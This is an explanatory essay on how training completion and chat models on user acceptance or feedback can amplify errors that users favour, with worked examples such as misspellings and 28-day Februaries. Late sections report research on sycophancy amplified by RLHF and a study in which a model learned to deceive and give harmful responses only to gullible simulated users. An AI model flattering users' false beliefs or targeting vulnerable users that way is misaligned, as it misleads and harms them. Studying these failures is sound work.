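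The rule gives these results for the calendar function, along with a correct but unfamiliar bug fix that few users accept:

| Output | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 28-day February (wrong) | 40% | 0.15 |
| Leap-year version (correct) | 35% | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar bug fix (correct) | 20% | −0.05 |
| No suggestion | none | 0 |

The wrong function earns the most, and the model does better to show nothing than to show the bug fix.

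Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. To see how it can still matter, let c be the chance that a suggestion is correct, a the acceptance rate for correct suggestions and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then p = ca + (1 − c)b, and the expected reward is

ca + (1 − c)b − 0.25.

Raising the probability that a suggestion is correct from 0 to 1 changes the expected reward by a − b, where a and b are the rates at which users accept correct and wrong suggestions. Correctness affects training only through this difference. If users accept 60% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right more often receives much more reward. If they accept 35% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, it receives less.

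The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) shows one way to include size. For a suggestion of n characters, the reward is (1 − α)n − β if the user accepts it and −αn − β if the user ignores it. Here α is the penalty for reading each character and β the penalty for looking at the suggestion, both relative to the time it takes to type a character. The expected reward is positive when the probability of acceptance, p, is greater than α + β/n. With the paper's default values, this threshold is about 19% for one character and 10% for five.

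Experiments with this reward used simulated users who accepted a suggestion exactly when it matched what they meant to type. The experiments provided no evidence that reinforcement learning made typing faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. Popular errors could not arise in these simulations because the users made no typos and never accepted a wrong word.

### The policy gradient and fresh data

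The reward rule says how good each output is, and the policy gradient turns those scores into a change in the weights. The average reward in a context x is the sum, over all possible outputs y, of π(y | x) r(y), where r(y) is the reward. To raise it, training needs its gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the average fastest. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the average reward is

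E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)],

where E means the average over outputs drawn from the current model. A developer can estimate it without listing every possible output. The model shows suggestions, users respond, and each response pushes the weights towards or away from the suggestion that drew it. An accept pushes towards the suggestion with a strength of 0.75, and a reject pushes away with a strength of 0.25.

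The average used to compute a training update has to be over outputs from the current model, but every update changes the model, so older logs no longer match it. Suppose the old version wrote a completion in 1% of cases and the new version writes it in 20%. The old log then has only a twentieth of the examples it needs. The developer could count each example 20 times, but then one accidental press of Tab would also count 20 times. This weighting also can't correct for outputs that the old version never showed.

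This is why Cursor releases new versions of Tab so often. At the time of Jackson and colleagues' post, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step. The equivalent cycle for the coding agent Composer takes about five hours. In the post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so each update needs a large batch of responses. They add that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

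The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users mainly saw fewer suggestions they would have rejected. The reward was designed to produce this result, which helps users who are trying to concentrate. The post gives no figures on whether the accepted code was correct.

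Policy gradients can strongly discourage errors that users reject, since each rejection lowers the probability of the rejected output. But a wrong output that users accept gets the same reward of 0.75 as a correct one. As a separate safeguard, Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of evaluations before release to check for significant regressions. This can stop a bad version from reaching users if the evaluations cover its faults, but it doesn't change the reward that produced them.

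RLinf's open-source version of Cursor's method uses PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model. The developers ruled out GRPO, a common alternative that compares several answers to the same request, because a user normally sees and judges only one completion. They also left out the KL penalty, and they used a low learning rate to keep the model from drifting.

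RLinf had too few real users for an experiment, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the test score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same series. This shows that the training can raise its reward, but since an AI judge gave the scores in both training and testing, some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases.

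### Predicting users' reactions with a reward model

With a reward model, training no longer needs a live response to every output. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out the usual procedure, which starts from pairs of outputs in which someone preferred y₁ to y₂. The developer trains the reward model r to lower the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the model gives the preferred output a much higher score. With single responses in place of pairs, as in Meta's use of Love reactions, the model can predict the chance of a positive response directly.

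The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

An output's final probability depends on its probability under the reference model and on the reward model's prediction of how much users will like it. A higher β gives the reference model more weight relative to users' predicted approval.

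When a user accepts an error, it enters the reward model's training data as an example of something users like. This can then raise the model's scores for similar errors that no user has seen.

Reward models can also be wrong about outputs unlike any in the log. For the version based on editing costs, Misra and colleagues propose using the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the log reasonably well. This makes training cautious about unfamiliar outputs. It would do little about a popular error, because the log contains many cases in which users left the error uncorrected, and any model that fits those cases will predict a low cost. The method is also impractical to compute in general, and the team's experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

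A developer can add other terms to the reward. GitHub trains its completion model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and its definition of quality includes code that compiles. This discourages code with broken syntax even if users accept it. The 28-day function compiles, so discouraging it would require a reward that depends on what the code does when it runs.

### Preference pairs and single labels

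Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the mouse-tracking study used, trains on pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward becomes β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that is the same for every output in a given context. In the loss for a pair, that shared term cancels, which leaves

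−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

Training on the DPO loss makes the preferred output more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. In March 2026, Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* announced that the company was testing DPO so that its model would do more of what users like and less of what they don't.

Most completion tools show one suggestion at a time and so produce few natural pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. Let s be log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which measures how far training has raised the output above the reference model, and let z be an estimate of the average shift across outputs. The loss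 is

λ_D[1 − σ(β(s − z))] for a good output, and
λ_U[1 − σ(β(z − s))] for a bad one.

Training therefore raises accepted outputs by more than the average and pushes rejected ones below it. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The paper recommends giving the good labels a total weight 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If users accept 20% of suggestions, each accept should count as much as 4 to 6 rejects. Early in training, these weights raise any output with an acceptance rate above roughly 14% to 20%, depending on the ratio chosen, so they act much like Cursor's 25% threshold.

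KTO suits acceptance logs, which contain uneven numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples when training one model with KTO, and it still did better than the same model trained with DPO on all of them. Another model scored 53.5% on a test of school mathematics after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. These experiments used research datasets, mostly preference pairs that the team split into good and bad examples, so they do not show how well KTO works when users press keys by accident or respond in a hurry.

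In both methods an accepted error enters as the preferred or good output, but they respond differently when users disagree. Suppose that a share q of users prefers a wrong answer and the rest prefer the correct one. After ideal DPO training, the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one are the reference model's odds multiplied by

[q/(1 − q)]^(1/β).

If 60% prefer the wrong answer and β is 0.5, the multiplier is 2.25. If the reference model favours the correct answer by 3 to 1, the trained model will still favour it, by 1.33 to 1. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the multiplier is about 58, and the trained model will favour the wrong answer unless the reference model favoured the correct one by more than about 58 to 1.

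Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it a weakness that DPO can favour the minority's choice. They prove that a KTO update with equal weights raises the majority's choice relative to the minority's. This is an improvement when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, KTO lacks a protection that DPO gives if the reference model strongly favours the correct answer.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* proves that an example has almost no effect on KTO training once the model's probability for it has moved very far from the reference model's. This helps training ignore mislabelled examples. It also means that once training has made an error far more probable than it was under the reference model, neither a rejection from the rare user who notices it nor further acceptances will change the model much.

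Preference training on edits doesn't reinforce an error when the user leaves the text unedited, because the two texts in the pair are identical and produce no update. But users can also introduce errors. If someone changes "accommodation" to a version with one "m", the misspelling becomes the preferred half of the pair, and DPO will raise its probability.

### Learning from the user's next message

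Reducing a user's complaint to a label of good or bad discards most of what the user said. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the message itself. They use self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student, and give the user's next message only to the teacher.

Each training example consists of the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o. The model does not write a new answer. Instead, the program gives it the conversation again with the user's message added as a guide, and calculates how likely each token of the original answer now is. For token i, the training signal is

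A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens).

Training reinforces a token if the message makes it more likely, which gives a positive A_i, and discourages it if the message makes it less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a needless restatement. The user complains that they wanted only one word. The complaint makes the added words less likely, so the update discourages them. If a token's probability fell from 50% to 5%, its A_i would be log 0.1, or about −2.3.

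The team trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of user feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
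| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the filtered data produced modest but consistent gains, while training on the random data produced mixed results. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers alone lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit did not come from copying those answers. Many of them came from older models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

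The most relevant result for popular errors is on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training on WildFeedback and 36.5% after, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. This single round of learning from users neither corrected the misconceptions nor made them worse.

The method reinforces unnoticed errors less than a reward for acceptance would. A user who accepts the 28-day function and leaves sends no message, so there is no update. If the user goes on to an unrelated question, the signals are close to zero, though the researchers sometimes saw weakly positive ones. Explicit approval can reinforce the function, and pointing out the leap-year bug can make the model less likely to produce it.

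A user can also be wrong. If the model correctly gives February 29 days in 2028 and the user insists on 28, the added message is still an instruction to use that claim as guidance. The more readily the model goes along with the user, the more the update lowers the probability of the correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt containing the user's message to guide how the model interprets feedback.

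They also prove, under strong assumptions about users and models, that the method maximises the reward that the user privately assigns to answers. Their simulations are consistent with this: when a simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style to match. The AI judge in these personalisation tests was instructed to assess style and ignore factual correctness, so the results show that the model adapts to users, but not whether it stays accurate as it adapts.

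Li and colleagues sort the points in each message before self-distillation. The model's default behaviour changes only in response to points that any valid answer must satisfy. A second set of added weights handles optional refinements, and the system learns nothing from the rest. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This should stop one user's taste from becoming everyone's default. But the original model does the sorting without any outside check, so if it mistakes a user's false correction for a requirement, the error still enters training.

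## Why an error that most users accept wins

All of these methods make a model more likely to produce what users approve of. Whether an error becomes more or less common depends on how often users accept it compared with the correct output. The arithmetic is simplest if we assume that users respond the same way in every round of training, although in practice the model's suggestions also change what people write and accept.

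### Imitating typed text

Many people misspell "sacrilegious" as "sacreligious" because they expect the word to contain "religious". If 60% of a writing assistant's users do this, a model trained to predict what they type learns to give the misspelling a 60% probability. If the assistant samples its suggestions from the model, 60% of them will be wrong for this word. If it shows only the most likely spelling, all of them will be wrong.

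Showing the top choice amounts to a majority vote among the people the model imitates, and such votes often help. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model can sometimes outperform the best of those people if it picks its top choice, but not if it samples, because its output is then an average of theirs. Chess models trained on games by players rated below 1000 or 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 when they nearly always played their top choice. A model trained with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its players, which the paper links to less diverse data.

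Chess players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often sound. According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the majority can improve on individuals in this way only if their errors are uncorrelated. People who misspell "sacrilegious" mostly make the same mistake for the same reason, so the majority vote picks the misspelling.

### Acceptance rates in a mixed population

Suppose instead that the developer trains on acceptance, and that 90% of users cannot spot the misspelling. These users accept "sacreligious" 75% of the time but the correct spelling only 55% of the time, because it looks odd to them. The other 10% know how the word is spelled.

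| Users | Accept the wrong spelling | Accept the right spelling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% who cannot spot the error | 75% | 55% |
| 10% who can | 5% | 95% |
| Everyone | 68% | 59% |

The bottom row is a weighted average. For the wrong spelling it is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 5% = 68%, and for the right one it is 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 95% = 59%. The misspelling is a popular error because its average is higher.

To find how many knowledgeable users it would take to reverse this, let s be their share. Overall acceptance is 0.75 − 0.70s for the wrong spelling and 0.55 + 0.40s for the right one. The right spelling leads when

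0.55 + 0.40s > 0.75 − 0.70s,

which gives s > 0.20/1.10, or about 18%. The threshold is well below half because the knowledgeable users have much stronger views. They favour the right spelling by 90 percentage points, while the others favour the wrong one by only 20.

Training on acceptance makes an error more common relative to the correct output whenever users accept the error more often. The share of users who would have typed the error themselves affects how often the model produces it at first, but not whether training makes it more or less common. If 60% of users type a misspelling, but users accept it 50% of the time and the correct spelling 80% of the time, training will make the misspelling less common. A misspelling that only 2% of users would have typed will spread if users accept it more often than the correct spelling.

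### Repeated training on accepted outputs

Suppose the model initially produces the wrong spelling 40% of the time, perhaps because it learned partly from edited books. The developer collects the suggestions that users accept and trains the next model to imitate them. Out of 1,000 suggestions, users accept 272 of the 400 wrong ones and 354 of the 600 correct ones. The new training data are therefore 272/626, or 43%, wrong.

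Each round multiplies the odds of the error by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

new odds = old odds × 0.68/0.59.

The odds of an error start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and grow by about 15% per round. After five rounds the model is wrong about 58% of the time, and after ten, about 73%. At the same growth rate, the misspelling that starts at 2% would still become the more common form, but only after 28 rounds.

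Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. In their setup, users pick one of K outputs and are more likely to pick one with a higher reward, meaning one they like better. The next model trains only on the outputs users picked. Over repeated rounds, the model's output converges on whatever has the highest reward among the things it could already produce, even if the difference in reward is small.

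The error spreads faster when each user has more suggestions to choose from. Suppose each user sees two suggestions and, when the spellings differ, picks the error over the correct spelling in the ratio 68 to 59. One round then raises the error's share from 40% to only 41.7%, because many pairs contain the same spelling twice and choosing between them changes nothing. As the number of suggestions, K, becomes very large, the update approaches the odds formula above.

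Ferbach and colleagues also tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own outputs, selected by how confidently a classifier labeled them. The scoring rule did not refer to specific categories, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of images became steadily more uneven. When they added real images at each round, the categories stayed roughly balanced.

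In the spelling example, mixing in old data also limits the error. If half of each round's data come from the original model, which is wrong 40% of the time, the error levels off at about 43.5%. If only a tenth do, it levels off at about 67%. The old data contain the original error, so they limit its growth but don't remove it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from reference data when exposure also changes what users like.

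### Reward training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can move much faster. If the reward is the acceptance rate and training reaches the optimum described earlier, each output's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(acceptance/β). The odds of the error become

new odds = old odds × exp((0.68 − 0.59)/β).

With β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(1.8), or about 6, and the share of wrong spellings rises from 40% to 80% in one round. Cursor's simplified reward would give the same result if the assistant always showed a suggestion, because subtracting 0.25 from both expected rewards leaves the gap between them at 0.09.

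*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this kind of training as updating a belief, with the old model as the prior odds and the reward as evidence. A nine-percentage-point gap in acceptance then counts as evidence of about six to one for the wrong spelling, although it only measures what users accept.

The effect of further training on the same acceptance rates depends on the reference model. If the developer keeps penalising distance from the original model, the error's share stays at 80%. If the second round instead penalises distance from the new model, the odds of the error rise by another factor of six and its share reaches 96%.

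| Rounds | Training on accepted outputs | KL penalty, original reference | KL penalty, new reference each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 43% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 47% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 58% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | over 99.9% |

A developer who resets the reference model at every release can stay close to the previous model each time and still end up far from the first one. Two such rounds have the same effect as one round with β halved.

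With β = 1, one round raises the error only from 40% to 42%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) discusses β = 0.001, where the optimal policy effectively gives a single answer. In the spelling example, the correct form would almost disappear at that setting, even though 59% of users accept it.

These figures assume that there are only two possible outputs, that users' acceptance rates stay fixed, that the log is large enough to measure those rates accurately, and that the model can learn one word's spelling without affecting others. Real training falls short of the optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms only approximate this objective. The actual speed could therefore be quite different, but the direction depends only on which output users accept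 more often.

The calculation also assumes that the assistant samples its suggestions. If it showed only its top choice, a model that gave the wrong spelling a 40% probability would always show the correct one, and a model that gave it a 60% probability would always show the wrong one. Either model could keep its answer indefinitely, because users would never have the chance to accept the other spelling.

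### A general condition for amplification

Real models have many ways to be right or wrong, and users like some of them more than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training amplifies a whole class of bad answers. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but their theorem applies to any undesirable property of an answer.

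Let p be the original model's probability of giving a bad answer. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its bad answers, m₀ the average over its good ones, and Z the average over all of them. After optimal training, the probability of a bad answer changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

The change is positive exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. In the spelling example, scaling so that m₀ = 1 gives m₁ = 6.05 and Z = 0.4 × 6.05 + 0.6 = 3.02. The change is 0.24 × 5.05/3.02, or 40 percentage points, which matches the rise from 40% to 80%.

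The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it is almost sure. Users' mistakes therefore do the most damage on questions where the model is unsure, at least within one round. Over several rounds, an error that starts out rare can still become the model's usual answer. With β = 0.05, an error that starts at 2% rises to 11% after one round, and to 82% after three if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

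When training is gentle (a large β), the condition simplifies, and bad answers become more common if their average reward is higher than that of good answers. Stronger training gives more weight to the best-liked answers in each class, which can reverse the outcome. Suppose that users accept correct explanations of a topic 59% of the time. They accept most wrong explanations (90% of them) 50% of the time, but they accept the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, 80% of the time. The average acceptance rate for wrong explanations is 53%, so gentle training with β = 1 reduces their share from 40% to about 39%. Stronger training with β = 0.05 favors the persuasive ones enough to raise the share of wrong explanations to about 82%. A developer who checked only the average acceptance rates of right and wrong answers would miss this increase.

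Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward back to people's choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward when the average of these log-odds is positive. A few pairs in which nearly everyone prefers the correction can therefore outweigh many in which people only slightly prefer the agreeing answer. For example, if people prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and correcting answers get the higher average reward.

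The team tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The team then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others.

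Picking the highest-scoring sample can greatly amplify an error that the reward model only slightly prefers, because it ignores the size of the gap. If a reward model always scores "sacreligious" slightly above "sacrilegious", the highest-scoring of four samples is misspelled unless all four are correct. A model that misspells the word 40% of the time would then have a misspelled answer selected 87% of the time.

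The paper also conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since people who hold a misconception will tend to favour answers that share it. Acceptance signals would be especially prone to this bias because they nearly always come from the person who made the request. The team did not test this conjecture, and the paper's theorems assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

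### Noisy rewards

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same condition for training with an automatic checker that sometimes rewards wrong answers and sometimes fails to reward right ones. It defines J as the share of right answers that earn a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. In its analysis, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Treating users as the checker gives J = 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09.

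The team tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. As long as J was positive, more noise mainly slowed the learning. This supports using crude signals, since careless users can still improve a model if they are slightly more likely to accept correct work than incorrect work.

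*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found the same for code tests that passed some wrong programs but still favoured right ones overall. Training did not amplify the errors in any of the three model families tested. However, the paper warns against judging a reward by its average. Users could have a J of 0.3 across all the words an assistant completes but a negative J for "sacrilegious", and the model learns that word from users' responses to it.

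*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the harm from mistakes in the reward depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random mistakes, such as those caused by accidental presses of Tab, mostly delay learning, since they affect right and wrong suggestions alike. A popular error is easy to reproduce because the model already produces it and users reward it in the same context every time.

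### When pooling users helps

Developers might hope that millions of users will cancel out one another's mistakes. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters judge independently and each has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

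If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, from about 25% with 11 voters to about 2% with 101.

A user can accept both spellings or neither, so acceptance is not quite a vote. Only users who would accept exactly one spelling favour either side. If each user's two decisions are independent, 30.4% of users would accept only the wrong spelling and 21.4% only the right one, which gives the right spelling 41% of the votes among these users. In a group of 101 of them, the majority would favour the right spelling about 4% of the time, and in a larger group even less often. More data therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong spelling, because it shows more accurately what users accept.

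Users' judgments also aren't independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Users who have never met can all accept the misspelling "sacreligious" because they expect to see "religious" in it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows why agreement is less reassuring when errors are correlated. Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all wrong in only 0.24% of cases if they err independently, but in 30% if their mistakes always coincide.

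Looking at each shared cause separately may preserve the theorem's assumption of independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this creates a problem for its assumption that people are right more often than not. When everyone sees the same misleading word, their remaining differences may well be independent. However, people who are right more often than not across all problems may still be wrong more often than not on the misleading ones.

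Suppose the right spelling gets 70% of users' votes for nine words in ten and 41% for the tenth. Users are then right 67% of the time on average. With enough data, the majority gets the nine words right and the tenth wrong, so the model's accuracy settles at 90%. That is much better than the average user, which is a fair argument for pooling votes. But the model gets worse on the tenth word as it improves on the others, and the rise in overall accuracy can hide this.

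### Obvious errors and expert users

Training can remove an error before it is obvious to everyone. Suppose the editor underlines "sacreligious" in red, and some of the 90% of users who could not spot the error now hesitate. The wrong spelling falls behind the correct one once this group's acceptance of it drops from 75% to below 65%, even if most of the group still accepts it.

A more expert group of users has a similar effect. If 30% of users can spot the misspelling, overall acceptance is 54% for the wrong spelling and 67% for the right one. Five rounds of training on accepted outputs then reduce the error rate from 40% to about 18%. An assistant used mainly by copy editors could therefore improve under the same training that makes a general assistant worse.

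The 18% threshold is a share of responses, not of users. If 25% of users know the word but each responds half as often as the others, they supply 14% of the responses and the error wins. If knowledgeable users check only half of what they see and respond to the rest like everyone else, about 36% of users would need to know the word. Giving reliable users more weight in training would lower the share needed.

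Even when users favour the correct answer, training can reinforce it only if the model sometimes produces it, because, as Rad and colleagues note, reward training cannot create an answer with zero initial probability. A KL penalty can also preserve an error that the original model strongly favours. The formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) implies that a model that starts out wrong 99% of the time is still wrong 98.5% of the time after training, even if people prefer the correct answer by 60 to 40.

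### Models that can tell users apart

The knowledgeable 10% can influence what everyone sees only while the model treats all users alike. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls an annotator's identity "hidden context" when it affects the responses but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning then combines everyone's views by the Borda count. This method ranks each output by how well it does on average against the alternatives, so minority views still count towards the average.

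A writing assistant may be able to infer from the rest of the document whether a user knows the word. If it can separate the two groups perfectly, it learns from each group's own acceptance rates. For users who cannot spot the error, each round of training on accepted outputs multiplies the odds of the wrong spelling by 0.75/0.55. After five rounds, they see the wrong spelling 76% of the time, while knowledgeable users almost never see it. The error rate across all users is 68%, compared with 58% when the model cannot tell the groups apart.

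Separating the groups also removes the protection that experts give everyone else. If half of all users knew the word, training on pooled responses would nearly eliminate the misspelling. A model that could identify those users would stop showing them the misspelling and show it more and more to the other half. The acceptance rate would rise in both groups, and the people best able to report the error would no longer see it.

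An experiment with simulated users suggests that models can learn such distinctions from very few examples. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a language model trained on user feedback from therapy-style conversations. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful responses, the model learned to give harmful responses to those users and behaved normally with the rest. It used clues in the conversation about each user's character, and the effect persisted when the researchers stopped telling the model that these users were gullible.

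## How shown suggestions alter the next round of data

The calculations so far assumed that users respond the same way in every round. In practice, a suggestion also changes what people write. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model helps produce the data that its next version trains on.

Suppose 100 people need the word "sacrilegious" and 60 of them would misspell it without help. The assistant shows everyone "sacreligious", the spelling it rates most likely. Half the users accept whatever it shows, and the other half type the word as they would have without it. Of the 40 people who would have spelled it correctly, 20 accept the misspelling, so the finished documents contain 80 misspellings instead of 60.

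The log records 50 acceptances of the misspelling. Thirty came from people who would have misspelled the word anyway and 20 from people who would have spelled it correctly, but the records look identical. A model trained on the finished documents learns to give the misspelling an 80% probability. A model trained only on accepted suggestions gets no examples of the correct spelling.

The number of misspellings can level off. If people's own habits stay the same, the second round also produces 80 misspellings, and the number rises further only if more people start to misspell the word without help. The loop can also spread correct answers. If only 40 of the 100 people would have misspelled the word, the assistant would show the correct spelling, and misspellings would fall to 20.

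In this example, users can accept only the spelling on the screen, and seeing it changes what some of them write. The misspelling then replaces the correct word in the training data.

### Users can accept only what they see

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to label the medical terms in doctors' notes, using a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. For each term a clinician selected, the software offered a list of ten possible labels, and the clinician could search for others. For some terms, the researchers secretly removed the correct label from one group's list. That group labelled 53% of these terms correctly, compared with 76% for clinicians who had the full list or no list.

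The clinicians had learned when to distrust the software. They searched in 82% of cases where it usually had no good answer, but in only 73% where the researchers had removed an answer it would normally have offered. Some settled for a similar but less suitable label, such as "ultrasonography" instead of "echocardiogram". A log of these choices would record "ultrasonography" as approved, with no sign that a better label existed.

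The same limit applies to data that developers already collect. Midjourney, an image generator, makes four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. As Ferbach and colleagues point out, the public dataset JourneyDB consists of images that users picked in this way. A model trained on it can learn which of the four images users liked best, but not whether they would have preferred an image that Midjourney did not produce.

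### How suggestions change what people write

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a starting point one has already seen. In the second part of Levy and colleagues' experiment, the software filled in some labels in advance. When these labels were right, clinicians accepted more than 99% of them, whereas clinicians working without them found and correctly labelled only 86% of the same terms. When the labels were wrong, the median clinician accepted 17% of them unchanged. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and were not clearly linked to the person's earlier performance. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, as the label for a persistent cough.

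The suggestions also led clinicians to miss more of the harder terms that the software had left blank. Those who received suggestions marked 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. The first group did not notice this, and said in the exit survey that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find. A model's omissions, as well as its errors, can therefore pass into the next dataset.

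Suggestions also change ordinary writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, some of whom wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans, even when they described their own food and festivals. A developer who trained on the resulting text would have fewer examples of how Indians write without help.

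In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. With the suggestion, the share of distinct words their text had in common with the AI's rose from 9.3% to 10.8%, and their text matched the AI's attitude towards particular points more often. Similarity in overall meaning also rose, but that increase could be due to chance. Most of the effect came from an analytical task in which the AI gave a complete answer. These average changes are modest, and they don't measure errors.

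*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for such changes, based on people's accounts of writing with an assistant that inserted opinionated suggestions at the cursor. The suggestions interrupted the writers' thinking and shifted their attention from forming their own ideas to deciding whether they agreed with the assistant's. If that happens often, researchers cannot recover from a log what a person would have written, because the person never thought of it.

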